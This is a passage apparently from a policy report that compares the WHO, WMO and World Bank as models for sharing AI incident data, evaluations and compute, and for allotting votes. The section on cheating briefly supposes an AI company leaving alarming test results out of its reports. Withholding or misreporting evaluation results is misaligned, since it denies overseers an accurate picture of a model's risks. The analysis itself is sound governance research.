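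African governments go further and propose a "federated model", in which samples and sequences would stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would have to accept that country or region's terms of use and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before seeing any of the data. This would close the gap in the influenza framework, but it could delay research in the first days of an outbreak. At that stage of the COVID-19 outbreak, Moderna had the virus's genome simply because scientists had published it.

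Some negotiators doubt that such controls would work, because manufacturers may obtain sequences anyway. According to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026), Pakistan answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. Pakistan's argument persuasively explains why states would share, but a company could still use a sequence that someone else has posted online.

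Members also disagree about when the duty to share begins. Many developed countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, according to Ramakrishnan (2026). Others want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in a remote animal population may not yet threaten anyone. Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), but would not promise vaccines or treatments at that stage. One developing-country delegate said that countries could not accept a duty to share on those terms.

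### Who pays the WHO

The WHO's dependence on voluntary contributions limits what it can do about any of this. In 2020–21, members' dues supplied less than a fifth of its income, and donors earmarked nearly nine-tenths of the voluntary contributions for particular purposes. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest donors, gave heavily to polio eradication, for example, and a Director-General could not simply use that money to hire more staff to watch for new outbreaks.

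In 2022 WHO members agreed to raise dues in steps until they equal half of the base budget for 2022–23, aiming to get there by 2028–29, or by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20 per cent increase in 2023 and another in 2025. Together these would have raised dues for a two-year budget period from about $957 million to $1.38 billion, but the United States owed 22 per cent of that. Without the US share, dues come to about $1.07 billion, roughly a quarter of the budget for 2026–27.

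The secretariat first proposed $5.3 billion for that two-year budget, but members approved $4.2 billion in May 2025. Six months later, the WHO still lacked about $1 billion of the reduced amount.

### The United States and Argentina leave

President Donald Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. He had begun to withdraw in 2020, but Joe Biden reversed the decision. In the 2025 order, Trump accused the WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members, and complained that the United States paid far more than China. This was true of total contributions, but the gap in dues was smaller, with the United States paying 22 per cent and China about 15 per cent. Most of the American money was voluntary, and the government could have cut it without leaving.

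The WHO's constitution has no procedure for withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current year. The United States left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. American officials denied that the country had to pay before leaving, and the WHO had no way to make it do so.

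Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave as well. President Javier Milei's government cited deep disagreements over health policy, especially the long lockdown under his predecessor, and said the WHO was not independent of political influence. Argentina's dues were small, so its departure mattered mainly as a sign that other governments might follow.

The American withdrawal had much larger effects. The United States had given the WHO nearly $1.3 billion in 2022–23, more than four-fifths of it voluntary. In late 2025 the WHO expected to lose about 2,400 of its 9,400 staff by mid-2026 through job cuts, retirements and other departures. It halved its senior management team and cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34. A network of more than 700 laboratories that tests for measles and rubella was at risk of closing because its only funder had been the United States, which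 gave it about $8 million a year.

Other members kept the WHO running by approving the second increase in dues after the United States had announced its departure. China also pledged $500 million over five years. That money helps, but it gives China, a rival of the United States, more influence over an organisation that the US government had already accused of favouring China.

The United States also took no part in the final talks on the Pandemic Agreement and will not be bound by it, the BBC reported. It has instead negotiated health agreements directly with African governments, asking some of them for pathogen samples and data in return for aid. If enough countries accept such terms, American manufacturers could get much of what they need without promising the WHO anything.

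### What countries could trade for access to AI

The pathogen bargain works because each side has something the other lacks. In AI, a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, have the frontier models, most of the knowledge about how those models fail and much of the compute, so a country without such companies would have to offer something else in return.

Evidence from an attack is the closest equivalent to a virus sample. Suppose AI agents break into a Kenyan hospital's computers. Security companies elsewhere could use the hospital's logs to learn how the agents got in and build a defence. Under a system like the influenza framework, Kenya would send the logs to an international AI body. Before receiving them, a company would have to sign a contract to supply the resulting software fixes and detection tools to all members at the same time. But the system would have the same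 gap as the influenza framework, because a developer whose model carried out the attack might find the same evidence in its own records and so have no obligation to supply anything.

Countries could also offer access to their markets. A developer would let the AI body's evaluators test a model before release, and members would accept the results instead of each demanding its own tests. The developer would save time, and members would learn about risks that few of them could assess alone. This trade depends on members having rules that the tests would satisfy, because a developer that can already sell its model everywhere without testing gains nothing by letting the evaluators test it.

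Under Ho and colleagues' suggestion of members-only access to AI or compute, states would accept safety rules in exchange for the technology. The percentages in the health contracts would suit compute fairly well, because chips, like vaccine doses, cannot serve everyone at once. A developer could promise 10 per cent of its computing capacity free during a declared AI emergency and another 10 per cent at cost, which members could use to defend hospitals or power grids. But negotiators would have to define the emergency carefully. If they set the threshold as high as the Pandemic Agreement's, members could suffer a serious regional attack and receive nothing.

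### When the benefit is itself dangerous

In the health bargain, the dangerous material goes to a limited number of laboratories, and the benefits that come back are safe to distribute widely. An AI bargain could send the dangerous material to everyone, because a model that finds security flaws for a hospital's defenders can also find them for criminals. A government that receives the model's weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and pass them on, and nobody can recall them.

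Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the weights and letting members use the model over the internet. They could then check who is using it, watch for misuse and cut off abusers. But a member would depend on a foreign company in an emergency, and might have to reveal weaknesses in its power grid to that company. The company's government could also order it to stop the service, as India stopped vaccine exports. A contract could require the developer to arrange a second host in another country, although this would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

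The AI body could instead distribute only what the model produces, such as software fixes. This comes closest to handing out vaccines, but timing matters more. Vaccinating some people early does not harm those who wait, whereas a software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, which attackers may then exploit in countries that have not yet installed the fix. Poorer countries would therefore need to receive fixes at the same time as everyone else and have trained staff to install them, or a release could leave them more exposed than before.

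### If the leading country stays out

An AI body could sign contracts with American developers even if the United States did not join. The WHO's influenza contracts are with companies and do not depend on whether their home governments are members. But the US government could forbid its companies to share models or test results, for example through export controls. The AI body would also have less to bargain with than the WHO had in 2011. Influenza vaccine makers needed viruses from the WHO's network, whereas AI developers can build their models without any international body.

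Members could make companies need a contract by requiring one to sell AI in their countries. This might work for a market as large as the EU, or for a group of middle-sized countries acting together. A small country acting alone would probably lose the service. Even the larger group would face pressure, because its businesses would ask for the same models as their competitors abroad, and the United States could threaten trade sanctions.

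The body could survive a loss of money more easily than a loss of access. If dues followed the WHO's scale, an American withdrawal would remove 22 per cent of them. Members could prepare by holding a reserve and funding essential work, such as evaluations and emergency staff, from dues alone. They could also charge developers an annual fee, as the influenza framework charges manufacturers. The fee should follow a published formula, since a company that could negotiate its fee might use it to influence the evaluators it funds.

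Rules on withdrawal would help a little. A party to the Pandemic Agreement can give notice only after two years and leaves a year later, so it is bound for at least three years. An AI treaty could also require members to pay dues until they leave, but the unpaid American dues at the WHO show that such a rule does little to constrain a large state that ignores it.

Without the United States, the body could still test models on sale in its members' markets, collect reports of attacks and distribute defences. But it could not examine models that American companies were using internally before release, and China would be unlikely to accept limits on its developers while their main competitors were free of them. The United States could also offer chips and models directly to countries on its own terms, as it has done with health aid, and some members might prefer that offer to anything the body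 could provide.

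## How the WMO gets rival states to share weather data

Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) send one another weather observations around the clock, mostly free of charge, because they all need other countries' measurements for their own forecasts. Iran and North Korea are members, and the United States and the Soviet Union both took part throughout the Cold War. The exchange doesn't rely on contracts like those in the WHO's system for sharing pathogens, under which manufacturers promise vaccine in return for the virus samples that countries provide.

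### Organs, rules and money

Meteorologists from several countries founded the International Meteorological Organization in the 1870s to measure the weather the same way. It was an association of weather services, and its recommendations did not bind governments. In 1947 governments signed a convention that replaced it with the WMO, which began work in 1950 and now has 193 member states and territories.

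All members meet every four years as the World Meteorological Congress, which sets policy and appoints the secretary-general. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a two-thirds majority. An Executive Council of 37 directors of national weather services meets at least once a year. Two technical commissions of experts draft the detailed rules, one for observations and data systems and the other for services such as storm warnings.

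Under the WMO convention, members must do their utmost to carry out the Congress's decisions. A member that finds a technical requirement impracticable must tell the secretary-general why, and whether the problem is temporary. The WMO has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. The Congress can suspend a member's voting rights, but it uses this power mainly against members that don't pay their dues. Cutting a country off from the data exchange would make little sense, since the other members want its observations. In Eos' *Science Without Borders* (2023), the historian Paul Edwards says the WMO "can urge and cajole" but cannot make a country or company do anything.

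The WMO secretariat had 334 staff at the end of 2025 and received CHF 104.5 million that year, according to its *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Assessed contributions supplied 67 per cent of this and voluntary contributions 30 per cent, so the WMO depends much less on donors than the WHO does. The secretariat can be small because national governments own and pay for most of the stations, satellites and supercomputers.

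### From a balloon to a forecast

A forecaster can compare temperatures from two countries only if both measure them the same way. So WMO guidance specifies how high to mount a thermometer, how to shade it, and what surface should be under the station. It also sets common observation times and data formats.

In 1963 the WMO's Congress approved the World Weather Watch, which joined national networks into one system for observing the weather, transmitting the data and processing them into forecasts. The system now includes more than 10,000 surface stations, as well as radars, ocean instruments and satellites, according to Digital Watch's *World Meteorological Organization*.

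Suppose Kenya's weather service releases a balloon in Nairobi at noon, Greenwich time. Other countries release theirs at about the same time. As the balloon rises, its instruments send back temperature, humidity, pressure and wind readings by radio. The weather service puts the readings into the standard format and sends them over the WMO's telecommunication system. Within hours, global centres in Europe, the United States, China, Japan and elsewhere have combined them with millions of other observations to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere. The centres' computers then calculate how it will change over the coming days. The centres send the results back to Nairobi, where Kenyan forecasters adapt them to local conditions and issue warnings.

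### Why rivals took part

Weather crosses an ocean or a continent in a few days. A forecast for tomorrow can rely largely on nearby measurements, but one for next week needs observations from most of the world, including the territory of rivals. AI has not removed this dependence. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) says its AI model beats conventional ones by up to 20 per cent on some measures, but the model still has to start from an estimate of today's weather.

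President John F. Kennedy proposed international cooperation on weather forecasting to the UN General Assembly in 1961, and the Assembly asked the WMO for a plan. The American meteorologist Harry Wexler and the Soviet meteorologist Viktor Bugaev drafted it together. The resulting system had three world centres, in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne.

Both superpowers also had less generous motives. The historian Joshua Howe told Eos that they used scientific cooperation to compete for prestige, and the writer Andrew Blum sees the World Weather Watch as a way to extend American influence. Their rivalry may have helped cooperation, since each government wanted to show other countries what its satellites could do.

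Countries that need each other's weather data will still stop sharing it when it helps an enemy fight. During the Second World War, governments treated weather observations as military secrets because bombers, ships and invasion fleets depended on forecasts. Germany lost access to reports from the western Atlantic, where much of Europe's weather comes from, so in 1943 a German submarine crew secretly installed an automatic weather station on the coast of Labrador.

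### What happens when observations are missing

Researchers can measure the value of observations by leaving some out and rerunning an old forecast. McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut did this at ECMWF for *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy* (2014). ECMWF had correctly predicted that the 2012 storm would turn towards New Jersey. Without data from satellites in polar orbit, which supplied 90 per cent of the observations, its model would have given no useful warning four to five days before landfall. Without data from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, the model still predicted the landfall reasonably well.

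Losing a smaller source often does less damage. When the pandemic grounded most aircraft in 2020, forecasters lost a large share of the wind and temperature readings that airliners collect. Ingleby and colleagues, in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Weather Forecasts* (2021), found it difficult to see any significant decline in the accuracy of global forecasts, though large year-to-year variation in accuracy can hide a small loss. In experiments that removed all aircraft data, forecasts got worse, mainly at the altitudes where airliners fly.

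These studies suggest that the exchange could survive if one small country stopped contributing. That country would still have a reason to keep contributing, because foreign centres would make poorer forecasts for its territory without its observations. This makes the WMO's rules partly self-enforcing.

### The dispute over commercial data

From the 1980s, governments including those of Britain and the United States pressed their weather services to recover some of their costs. Meanwhile, a growing number of private forecasting companies could build products from data that taxpayers in other countries had paid for. France, for example, sent observations to the United States for its weather models, and American companies then sold forecasts back into France. Neil Gordon, who represented New Zealand at the WMO, told Eos that France might have stopped sending its data.

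In 1995, after weeks of tense negotiation, the Congress settled the dispute with Resolution 40, a compromise that lasted until 2021. Members agreed to exchange "essential" data free and without restrictions. They could attach conditions to "additional" data, for instance to stop foreign companies from reselling it in the country that supplied it.

In 2021 the Congress replaced it with the Unified Data Policy, which also covers oceans, ice, rivers, air quality and space weather. Under WMO (2021), members "shall" provide core data freely and "should" provide recommended data, but may attach conditions to it. Public researchers and teachers should get the recommended data free for non-commercial work.

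Although the policy uses the word "shall", it lets governments decide how, and to what extent, they make data available once they have done their utmost to comply. It also warns that the exchange cannot last without reciprocity. WMO (2023) explains that the policy itself creates no new duties, because the binding requirements are in the WMO's technical regulations. The Congress can therefore add a new kind of data without renegotiating the whole compromise.

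The two levels have helped the exchange continue during a war. Russia stopped supplying weather radar data two weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and some European agencies withheld data in response. In 2023 Petteri Taalas, then the WMO's secretary-general, said that both sides were still freely exchanging the essential data.

Private companies are harder to bring into this data sharing. Spire, an American company with more than a hundred small satellites, sells observations to the US government but restricts how the government can share them, because competitors could use the data too. Governments can pay extra for wider sharing rights. Taalas warned that rich countries might end up buying data that poor ones could not afford.

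### A minimum network and a fund to pay for it

Even governments willing to share weather data can share only what they measure. In 2019 the Congress began designing a Global Basic Observing Network, which sets a minimum level of observation for each country. In general, members need a surface station every 200 kilometres that reports hourly and a balloon station every 500 kilometres that launches twice a day. These requirements took effect in 2023, and Repnik (2026) calls them mandatory in *Innovating ways to support developing countries*.

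But countries also need money for equipment such as weather balloons to meet this legal duty. Nearly 90 per cent of the required observations are still missing across 77 of the poorest countries and small island states, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026). The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a fund that the WMO set up with the UN's development and environment programmes, gives these countries money and technical advice. Rich countries have a selfish reason to contribute, because gaps in Africa and the Pacific also make forecasts for Europe worse.

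Donors had paid in $133.4 million by the end of 2025, including $47.1 million that year, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). Norway had given the most, $29.2 million. In November 2025, SOFF (2025) also began seeking $200 million for a bond that would help 30 countries meet the minimum. It hoped to raise the money by the end of 2026.

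Spending has been slower than fundraising. By the end of 2025 the agencies carrying out the projects had spent $42.2 million. In Kiribati, the UN Environment Programme had used up its first payments of about $9.5 million, whereas the World Food Programme had spent only about $325,000 of the $7.5 million approved for its work in Mozambique. In the Solomon Islands, construction of new stations is delayed because workers must first clear unexploded bombs from the Second World War.

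### The budget crisis at the WMO

Members have shared data more reliably than they have paid their dues. At the end of June 2026, they owed CHF 73.2 million, slightly more than a full year's assessed contributions, according to WMO (2026). The general fund had enough cash for about two months, and a reserve could cover another month and a half. Thirty-seven members had lost their votes because they were more than two years behind on their dues.

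The United States' share of WMO dues is a little over a fifth, or about CHF 15 million a year. Devdiscourse's *WMO Faces Budget Restructuring Amidst Global Funding Delays* (2025) lists it among the late payers. Unpaid dues from earlier years grew by CHF 15.2 million during 2025, and a missed American payment could explain most of that increase. But many other members also pay late, and 99 had paid nothing that year by 30 April 2026, according to WMO's *Report of the Chair of the FINAC* (2026).

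Farge reported for Reuters in October 2025 that the WMO planned to cut 26 posts. It has also left positions unfilled and reduced travel, and Switzerland cancelled two years of repayments on the headquarters building. In June 2026 the Executive Council sorted the WMO's work into core functions, activities to scale back and activities to postpone, according to WMO (2026). Voluntary contributions have risen, and the total number of staff grew by five in 2025. But donors earmark most of these contributions for particular projects, so the money can't easily replace dues.

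American budget cuts have also led to fewer observations. In 2025 the US National Weather Service lost hundreds of staff and reduced or suspended balloon launches at about a dozen sites, and other countries could not order it to restore them.

### The IPCC and the UN's panel on AI

Governments also need help interpreting measurements. In 1988 the WMO and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess what scientists know about climate change. The IPCC does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists review published studies in cycles of five to eight years, and government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but governments find it difficult to dismiss conclusions they have accepted.

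The UN has designed its scientific panel on AI differently.

| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | WMO and UN Environment Programme, 1988 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Members | 195 governments, which elect a bureau of scientists | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Main output | Major assessments every five to eight years | A summary report every year |
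| Government approval of the text | Line by line for summaries | None |

The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two may share a nationality or employer. An annual report suits AI better than the IPCC's long cycle, during which several generations of models would appear. But governments can more easily ignore a report they have not negotiated, and the United States, which opposed the appointments, is one of the two leading AI powers.

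The AI panel also has less prior research and data to draw on than the IPCC had. *International AI Institutions* cites an objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and another that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need. Climate scientists could use measurements that weather services had collected to common standards for a century, while the AI panel has to rely on published research and whatever developers choose to disclose.

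The IPCC also shows how a major government's departure can hurt a panel. In February 2025 the US government stopped its scientists from attending an IPCC meeting in China and ended support for the staff of a working group that an American co-chaired. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. American universities have continued to nominate authors, so the panel has not lost all its American expertise. Funding is a more immediate problem, because the IPCC depends on voluntary contributions and the United States had been one of its main donors. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on the panel's next reports warned of a funding shortage in a November 2026 open letter.

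Trump's order did not include the WMO. One likely reason is that American forecasters use its data every day. By contrast, a government that dislikes the IPCC's conclusions can leave the IPCC without losing anything it needs. The AI panel has the same weakness, since anyone can read its findings.

### Which AI data could states pool?

An exchange of AI data would give states a more useful benefit that they could lose. It could cover compute, incidents and the results of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

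| Data | Who has them now | Who would gain most | Main reason to withhold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stocks of chips and major training runs | Developers, cloud companies and some governments | Governments that fear a rival's secret project | They reveal national strength and commercial plans |
| Incidents | Developers and victims | Others who run or defend against similar systems | Lawsuits, embarrassment and help to attackers |
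| Evaluation results | Developers and a few public institutes | Countries that cannot test models themselves | They show rivals what a model can do |

Compute would be the easiest of these to count. Members could report chips and electricity use in a common format, and an international body could publish regional totals without naming companies. But totals would not show whether anyone was training a dangerous model, and the United States and China would be reluctant to publish details that a rival could use for military planning.

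AI evaluators would need common methods before they could usefully share results. If one laboratory gives a model a single attempt at a task and another gives it ten attempts and a web browser, their scores can't be compared, just as temperatures can't be compared if one thermometer is in the shade and another is in the sun. Evaluators also have to change their tests often because models learn to solve the old ones, whereas a thermometer remains useful for decades.

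Those with the most AI data would often gain the least from sharing it. The American weather service runs some of the world's best forecasting models and still needs observations from Siberia and the Pacific, whereas an American AI company doesn't need Russian or Kenyan test results to train its next model. The company already knows more about its models than any foreign government does, and publishing everything it knows would mostly help its competitors.

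Incidents involving models with published weights are a partial exception. Developers cannot see how people use downloaded weights. Both American and Chinese developers publish such models, so each government could learn from attacks in the other's country. The two governments might agree to exchange the attackers' methods and the available defences but leave out the victims' names. How much they could exchange would depend on which incidents companies had to report to their own governments.

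Cheating would also be harder to notice than in meteorology. When a weather station stops reporting, forecasters elsewhere see the gap within hours. If it sends false temperatures, they can check them against satellite data and readings from neighbouring stations. An AI company that leaves an alarming test result out of its report creates no visible gap, and other countries may have no independent measurements for checking the results it does report.

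### The network of national AI institutes

Several governments have already begun to compare their tests. In November 2024, public AI institutes and offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a body more like the WMO's nineteenth-century predecessor, in which specialists agreed on how to take measurements before governments accepted any duty to share them.

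In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Meta had published the model's weights, so the institutes could run it without asking the company to reveal a secret. Test results for unreleased models are harder to share. Some institutes get early access to these models through voluntary agreements with developers, and a developer might refuse to take part if it expected the results to reach ten governments.

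The network has no treaty, no dues and no list of data that members must provide. It could adopt two levels of data like the WMO's. Members would have to share core data at once, including test methods, urgent warnings and defences. Detailed results for particular models would be recommended data, and an institute could limit who saw them. Sharing test methods would still be difficult for cyberattack skills, because the method itself may show an attacker what works, much as weather reports can help an enemy in wartime.

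Language may be a better place to start. In 2025 the network tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Kenya has no frontier developer, but its researchers can judge a model's answers in Swahili better than most American or British evaluators. The companies that sell these models in East Africa need those judgments, and so do governments whose citizens could get around the safeguards by switching languages. Richer members might have to pay for the work, as with the WMO's missing weather stations.

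## How the World Bank allots votes and attaches conditions to money

Weather services share observations because each needs the others' data. The World Bank Group can influence governments without such mutual need by offering them money with conditions attached. The countries that supply its capital get most of the votes, whereas the OPCW, WHO and WMO give every member one vote.

### Five institutions and one board

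The group has five institutions, and "the World Bank" usually means the first two in this table.

| Institution | Founded | What it does | How members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) | 1944 | Lends to governments of middle-income and some poorer countries | By shares, plus a small equal allotment |
| International Development Association (IDA) | 1960 | Gives grants and very cheap credits to the poorest countries | By donations, plus an allotment for membership |
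| International Finance Corporation (IFC) | 1956 | Invests in private companies in developing countries | By shares, plus a small equal allotment |
| Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) | 1988 | Insures investors against risks such as war and expropriation | By shares, adjusted so that rich and developing countries have equal totals |
| International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) | 1966 | Provides arbitration between investors and governments | One vote each |

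Each member appoints a governor, usually its finance minister. Under the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the governors meet every year and keep a few powers, such as admitting or suspending members and changing the amount of capital. They delegate most other decisions to 25 executive directors, who work in Washington and approve the loans. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France and Britain each appoint a director. Most other countries share one, and some directors represent 20 countries or more. A director who represents a group must cast all its votes the same way, even when its members disagree.

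The directors choose the president by a majority of votes. No rule requires the president to be American, but every president so far has been, because European governments support the candidate the United States proposes. By the same custom, a European leads the International Monetary Fund. In 2012 Nigeria's finance minister, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, stood against the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, and lost.

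The articles also place the headquarters in the country with the most shares. If China overtook the United States as the largest shareholder, the Bank would have to leave Washington.

### Bonds and donor rounds

The IBRD raises most of its money by selling bonds. Members had subscribed to about $330 billion of its shares by April 2026 but had paid in less than a tenth of that, and the rest is a guarantee. Under the original terms, which Justice Canada publishes, the Bank can call on four-fifths of each subscription only to meet its own obligations. It has never had to make such a call. Investors accept low interest because rich governments back the bonds, so the Bank can lend to a country like Indonesia more cheaply than private lenders would.

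IDA cannot rely on bonds to the same extent, because it gives away much of its money or lends it at little or no interest. Donors replenish its funds every three years. In December 2024 they pledged $23.7 billion, which the Bank planned to combine with repayments of old credits and some borrowing to reach $100 billion.

An AI body could copy the Bank's practice of funding loans with bonds only for projects that earn money. A data centre in Nairobi could repay a loan from customer fees, but donors would have to fund free computing time for universities or safety tests. The loans would also have to be short. The Bank often lends for 20 years or more, which suits a dam, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years.

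### Why the United States alone can block an amendment

Each IBRD member has one vote for every share it holds, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up 5.55 per cent of the total. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists 2,918,202 votes among 189 members in April 2026, so each member gets 857 basic votes. Palau holds only 16 shares, so nearly all of its 873 votes are basic votes. The United States has 466,319 votes, or 15.98 per cent. Japan has 6.88 per cent and China has 5.75 per cent.

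A simple majority of votes decides most questions, including loans, so other members can outvote the United States. In practice the directors seldom vote formally. An amendment to the IBRD's articles is much harder to pass, because three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of all votes, must accept it.

| | Votes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for an amendment | 2,480,472 | 85.00% |
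| Every member except the United States | 2,451,883 | 84.02% |
| Shortfall | 28,589 | 0.98% |

The other 188 members therefore cannot amend the articles without the United States. No other country can block an amendment alone, but Japan, China and Germany could together. Small countries can also block one if 76 of them refuse, because the remaining 113 members fall just short of the required three-fifths, however many votes they hold.

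Silence counts as refusal, because the threshold is a share of all votes rather than of votes cast. The opt-out rules at ICAO and the WHO instead treat silence as consent. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2024) shows that after the Bank's governors approved an amendment to remove a limit on lending, the Bank still had to ask every member to accept it.

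The United States has kept its veto over IBRD amendments despite a long fall in its share of the votes. Members raised the threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 per cent in 1989, when the American share was falling below the 20 per cent then needed to block them. Congress later authorised the American governor of the IFC to agree to the same change there, according to the U.S. Code's *22 U.S.C. § 282n*. The United States has no such veto at IDA, where amendments need only 80 per cent of the votes and it holds 9.52 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*.

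### Why the shares hardly move

Members review the IBRD's shares every five years against a formula that weights the size of a country's economy at 80 per cent and its donations to IDA at 20 per cent. The latest review found that 45 countries had fewer shares than the formula implied. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) describes China, India and Indonesia as markedly under-represented.

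Members still did not change the allocation of votes. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) says there was too little support for issuing new shares, which requires 75 per cent of the votes, or for increasing basic votes, which requires an amendment. A proposal to require a new president to win a majority of countries as well as a majority of votes also failed. Members did agree on a working group for low-income countries, which together hold 2 per cent of the votes, and on extra research staff for the largest groups. Bretton Woods Project (2026), an organisation that monitors the Bank, called the outcome "extremely disappointing".

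*World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (Bretton Woods Project, 2025) argues that even doubling or tripling basic votes would leave rich countries in control. That is right about the overall balance, but tripling them would end the American veto over amendments. Doubling basic votes would reduce the American share to 15.07 per cent, just enough to block an amendment, and tripling them would reduce it to 14.16 per cent. The United States could block either change, however, because increasing basic votes itself requires an amendment.

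The articles protect smaller shareholders too. When the Bank issues more capital, each member has a right to buy enough to keep its proportion of the total, and members can remove that right only unanimously. If an AI body based its initial voting shares on the AI industry of 2026, they could be equally hard to change, even though that industry would change much faster than the world economy.

### If votes followed compute

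Suppose an AI body has 100 members and allots votes according to the compute on each member's territory. The United States has 60 per cent of the compute, China has 16 per cent, and the other 98 members share the remaining 24 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate the rules.

| Rule for passing a decision | US votes | China's votes | Can the US decide alone? | Can the US block alone? | Can China block alone? |
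|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | 60% | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 85 per cent of votes | 60% | 16% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of votes, one-fifth of them basic | 48.2% | 13% | No | No | No |
| 85 per cent of votes, one-fifth of them basic | 48.2% | 13% | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of votes and majority of members | 60% | 16% | No | Yes | No |

In the first row, the other 99 members cannot outvote the United States even if they all agree. Basic votes change this only if they exceed about 17 per cent of the total. If *b* is the fraction of votes that are basic, the United States holds 60(1 − *b*) + *b* per cent. With basic votes at the Bank's 5.55 per cent, it still has a majority, at 56.7 per cent. When basic votes reach a fifth, as in the third row, the others could outvote it by 51.8 per cent to 48.2 if they all agreed.

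Under the double majority in the last row, the United States could block any measure but would need at least 50 other countries to pass one. This might be the most acceptable rule for both sides, though it would give the country with the most compute a veto over its own regulation.

Intelsat, which ran the first international communications satellites, had a version of this rule. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members, or 8.5 per cent if the matter was still undecided after 60 days. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that the United States could have built the system alone and gave up some control to make it international. Forethought calls the study a rough note and drew part of it from language models. The case still fits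 AI well, because a country that is far ahead may accept limits on its control if it expects other countries' participation to be worth more than the control it gives up.

Compute would be an awkward basis for votes. Members would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts for Malaysia or for the United States. Governments would also gain influence by building more data centres, including the kind the body was meant to restrain. Some might exaggerate their compute to gain votes, whereas a state that cheats at the OPCW leaves things out of its declaration.

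Weighted voting also has a different justification at a bank, where shareholders decide how to lend because they would bear the losses. If an AI inspectorate weighted votes by compute, the countries with the most to inspect would decide how strict inspections are, while the others would share the danger but have little say. The body could weight votes by contribution when deciding on its budget and shared compute, and give members equal votes on safety standards. It could also exclude an accused member from votes on violations, as the OPCW does when its Council considers stopping a challenge inspection.

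### What conditions achieve

Conditionality means making money depend on policies the borrower adopts. The Bank uses it in three main ways. For a loan to a government's general budget, the two sides agree on reforms, such as a new procurement law, and the Bank pays after the government carries them out. For a project such as a road, the conditions concern the project itself, for example compensation for people who lose their homes. Since 2012 the Bank has also offered loans that pay out in stages as independent checks confirm results.

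The Bank began attaching broad economic reforms to loans in 1980, but it often paid out when governments had only promised the reforms. The economist Paul Collier described how Kenya got Bank money for the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and reversed the reform each time. Bank staff advanced their careers by lending, which gave them a personal reason to keep accepting such promises.

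Economists have tested whether such loans changed policy, with mixed results. Dollar and Svensson examined about 220 of them in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000). Domestic politics, such as whether voters had elected the government and how long it had been in power, largely predicted which reforms succeeded. The number of conditions and the time Bank staff spent on a programme made no clear difference. In *What Did Structural Adjustment Adjust?* (2005), William Easterly looked at the countries that received the most of these loans from the Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and found no systematic improvement in their policies or growth.

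Smets and Knack reached a more favourable conclusion in *World Bank Lending and the Quality of Economic Policy* (2016). They found that policy improved as a country received more policy loans, though each further loan helped less. They also found that too many conditions might do harm. But they measured policy by the Bank's own ratings, and its staff may rate governments more highly for following their advice.

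These studies cannot easily isolate the effect of loans and their conditions. Countries in trouble borrow more, so bad results after a loan may reflect the trouble. Governments that already want to reform may also accept conditions more readily, which makes the conditions look effective. The safest reading is that money can help a willing government act sooner or overcome opponents at home, but rarely persuades an unwilling one to reform.

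In August 2023, for example, the Bank stopped new loans to Uganda's government because of a harsh law against homosexuality. Uganda kept the law, and in June 2025 the Bank said it would resume lending with extra measures to protect people from discrimination in Bank projects.

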